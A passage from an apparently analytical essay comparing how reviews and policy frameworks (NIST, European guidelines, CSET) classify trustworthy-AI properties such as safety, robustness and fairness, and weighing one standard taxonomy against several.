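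Liu and colleagues group safety with robustness in the chapters of their survey, but an earlier table separates them. It lists robustness as a technical matter, beside accuracy and explainability, and safety as a concern of users, beside privacy and usability. Both arrangements make sense, since false applications to a bank are a technical problem for its engineers and could also harm its customers.

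Kowald and colleagues regard safety as underpinning all six of their requirements, so they do not list it as a separate one. This avoids having to decide which other requirement to group it with, but an evaluator who works through the six could finish without testing for safety directly.

### Where the differences come from

The properties a review lists depend partly on its policy source. Probasco and colleagues took their keywords from NIST and so searched for "resilience", which the European requirements don't list separately. McCormack and Bendechache chose the European list because the other frameworks they found were influenced by it or overlapped heavily with it. Some of the agreement between reviews therefore comes from copying a common source, and is weak evidence that researchers reached the same conclusion independently.

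Reviews that start from the same source can still classify properties differently. Liu and colleagues also started from the European guidelines, but left human oversight out of their six main properties.

Authors also draw on their own disciplines. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) extends an older tradition of trustworthy computing, in which a Microsoft white paper named security, privacy, reliability and business integrity as four pillars. Wing adds properties such as fairness and explainability, which matter more once a program learns from data. Research on trust between people emphasizes competence, predictability, benevolence and integrity, according to Mehrotra and colleagues, while research on public institutions also covers whether they promote general welfare. Computer scientists have methods for testing robustness but not benevolence.

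Authors arrange their material mainly to suit their intended readers. Li and colleagues wrote for people who build AI products and organized their material by stage of development. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) did much the same for manufacturers, because practitioners often find general frameworks too abstract to use. *Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024) criticized "principle proliferation" and kept only the four most common principles from an earlier analysis.

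These causes are hard to separate. Li and colleagues worked for a company and wrote for developers, so either fact could explain why they chose stages.

### One standard taxonomy or several

A standard taxonomy would make reviews easier to compare. Reviewers currently may differ on whether to count papers about attacks as robustness research, so readers can learn little about the research from a difference between their counts. Probasco and colleagues also want policymakers and researchers to use the same terms, because a government that funds work on "safety" may otherwise get studies of unrelated topics, such as safety helmets.

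Governments and companies also have practical reasons for wanting a standard. CSET's *Summary of The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)* warns that differences between national definitions could substantially affect trade and make systems harder to use across borders. Toney-Wails and colleagues found such differences modest, but even modest differences can be expensive. For example, Japan's guidance calls for explanations case by case, while the UK's calls for people to be able to discuss a decision with a competent human, so a bank using the same loan model in both countries would need more trained staff in the UK.

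The argument for having several taxonomies is that their readers have different jobs. An engineer needs to know what to do before training, while a regulator needs to know which duties a bank has met. A single scheme for both might be too long for the engineer and too technical for the regulator.

An early standard can also go out of date. NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a draft meant to help organizations and countries agree, discussed eight characteristics. The framework that followed in 2023 had seven, and NIST is now revising it. A standard fixed in 2021 might not have covered truthfulness in chatbots or agents with the wrong objectives.

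A standard also gives power to whoever writes it. Mehrotra and colleagues call trustworthiness a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it. If a committee defined fairness only as a small accuracy gap, applicants' demands for a right to be heard would no longer count as complaints about fairness. A standard list also wouldn't settle what to do when properties conflict. *Trustworthy AI in practice* quotes an earlier analysis which found that organizations were converging on principles but had not made clear which should come first or who should enforce them.

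A better compromise is to standardize definitions and let authors group the properties as they like. Standardization has already begun. NIST took its definitions of reliability, robustness and safety from a 2022 ISO document, and Mehrotra and colleagues used the same document to analyse the papers they reviewed. Explainability will be harder to standardize, since Amazon's definitions of explainability and interpretability are nearly the reverse of NIST's.

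Researchers could also state what they changed and what they measured. The loan team would report that they trained the model to handle false incomes, measured its accuracy by age group and explained its refusals. An engineer could then classify the paper by stage and a regulator could classify it by requirement. Someone counting papers would know that it covered robustness, fairness and explainability even if its abstract used none of those words.
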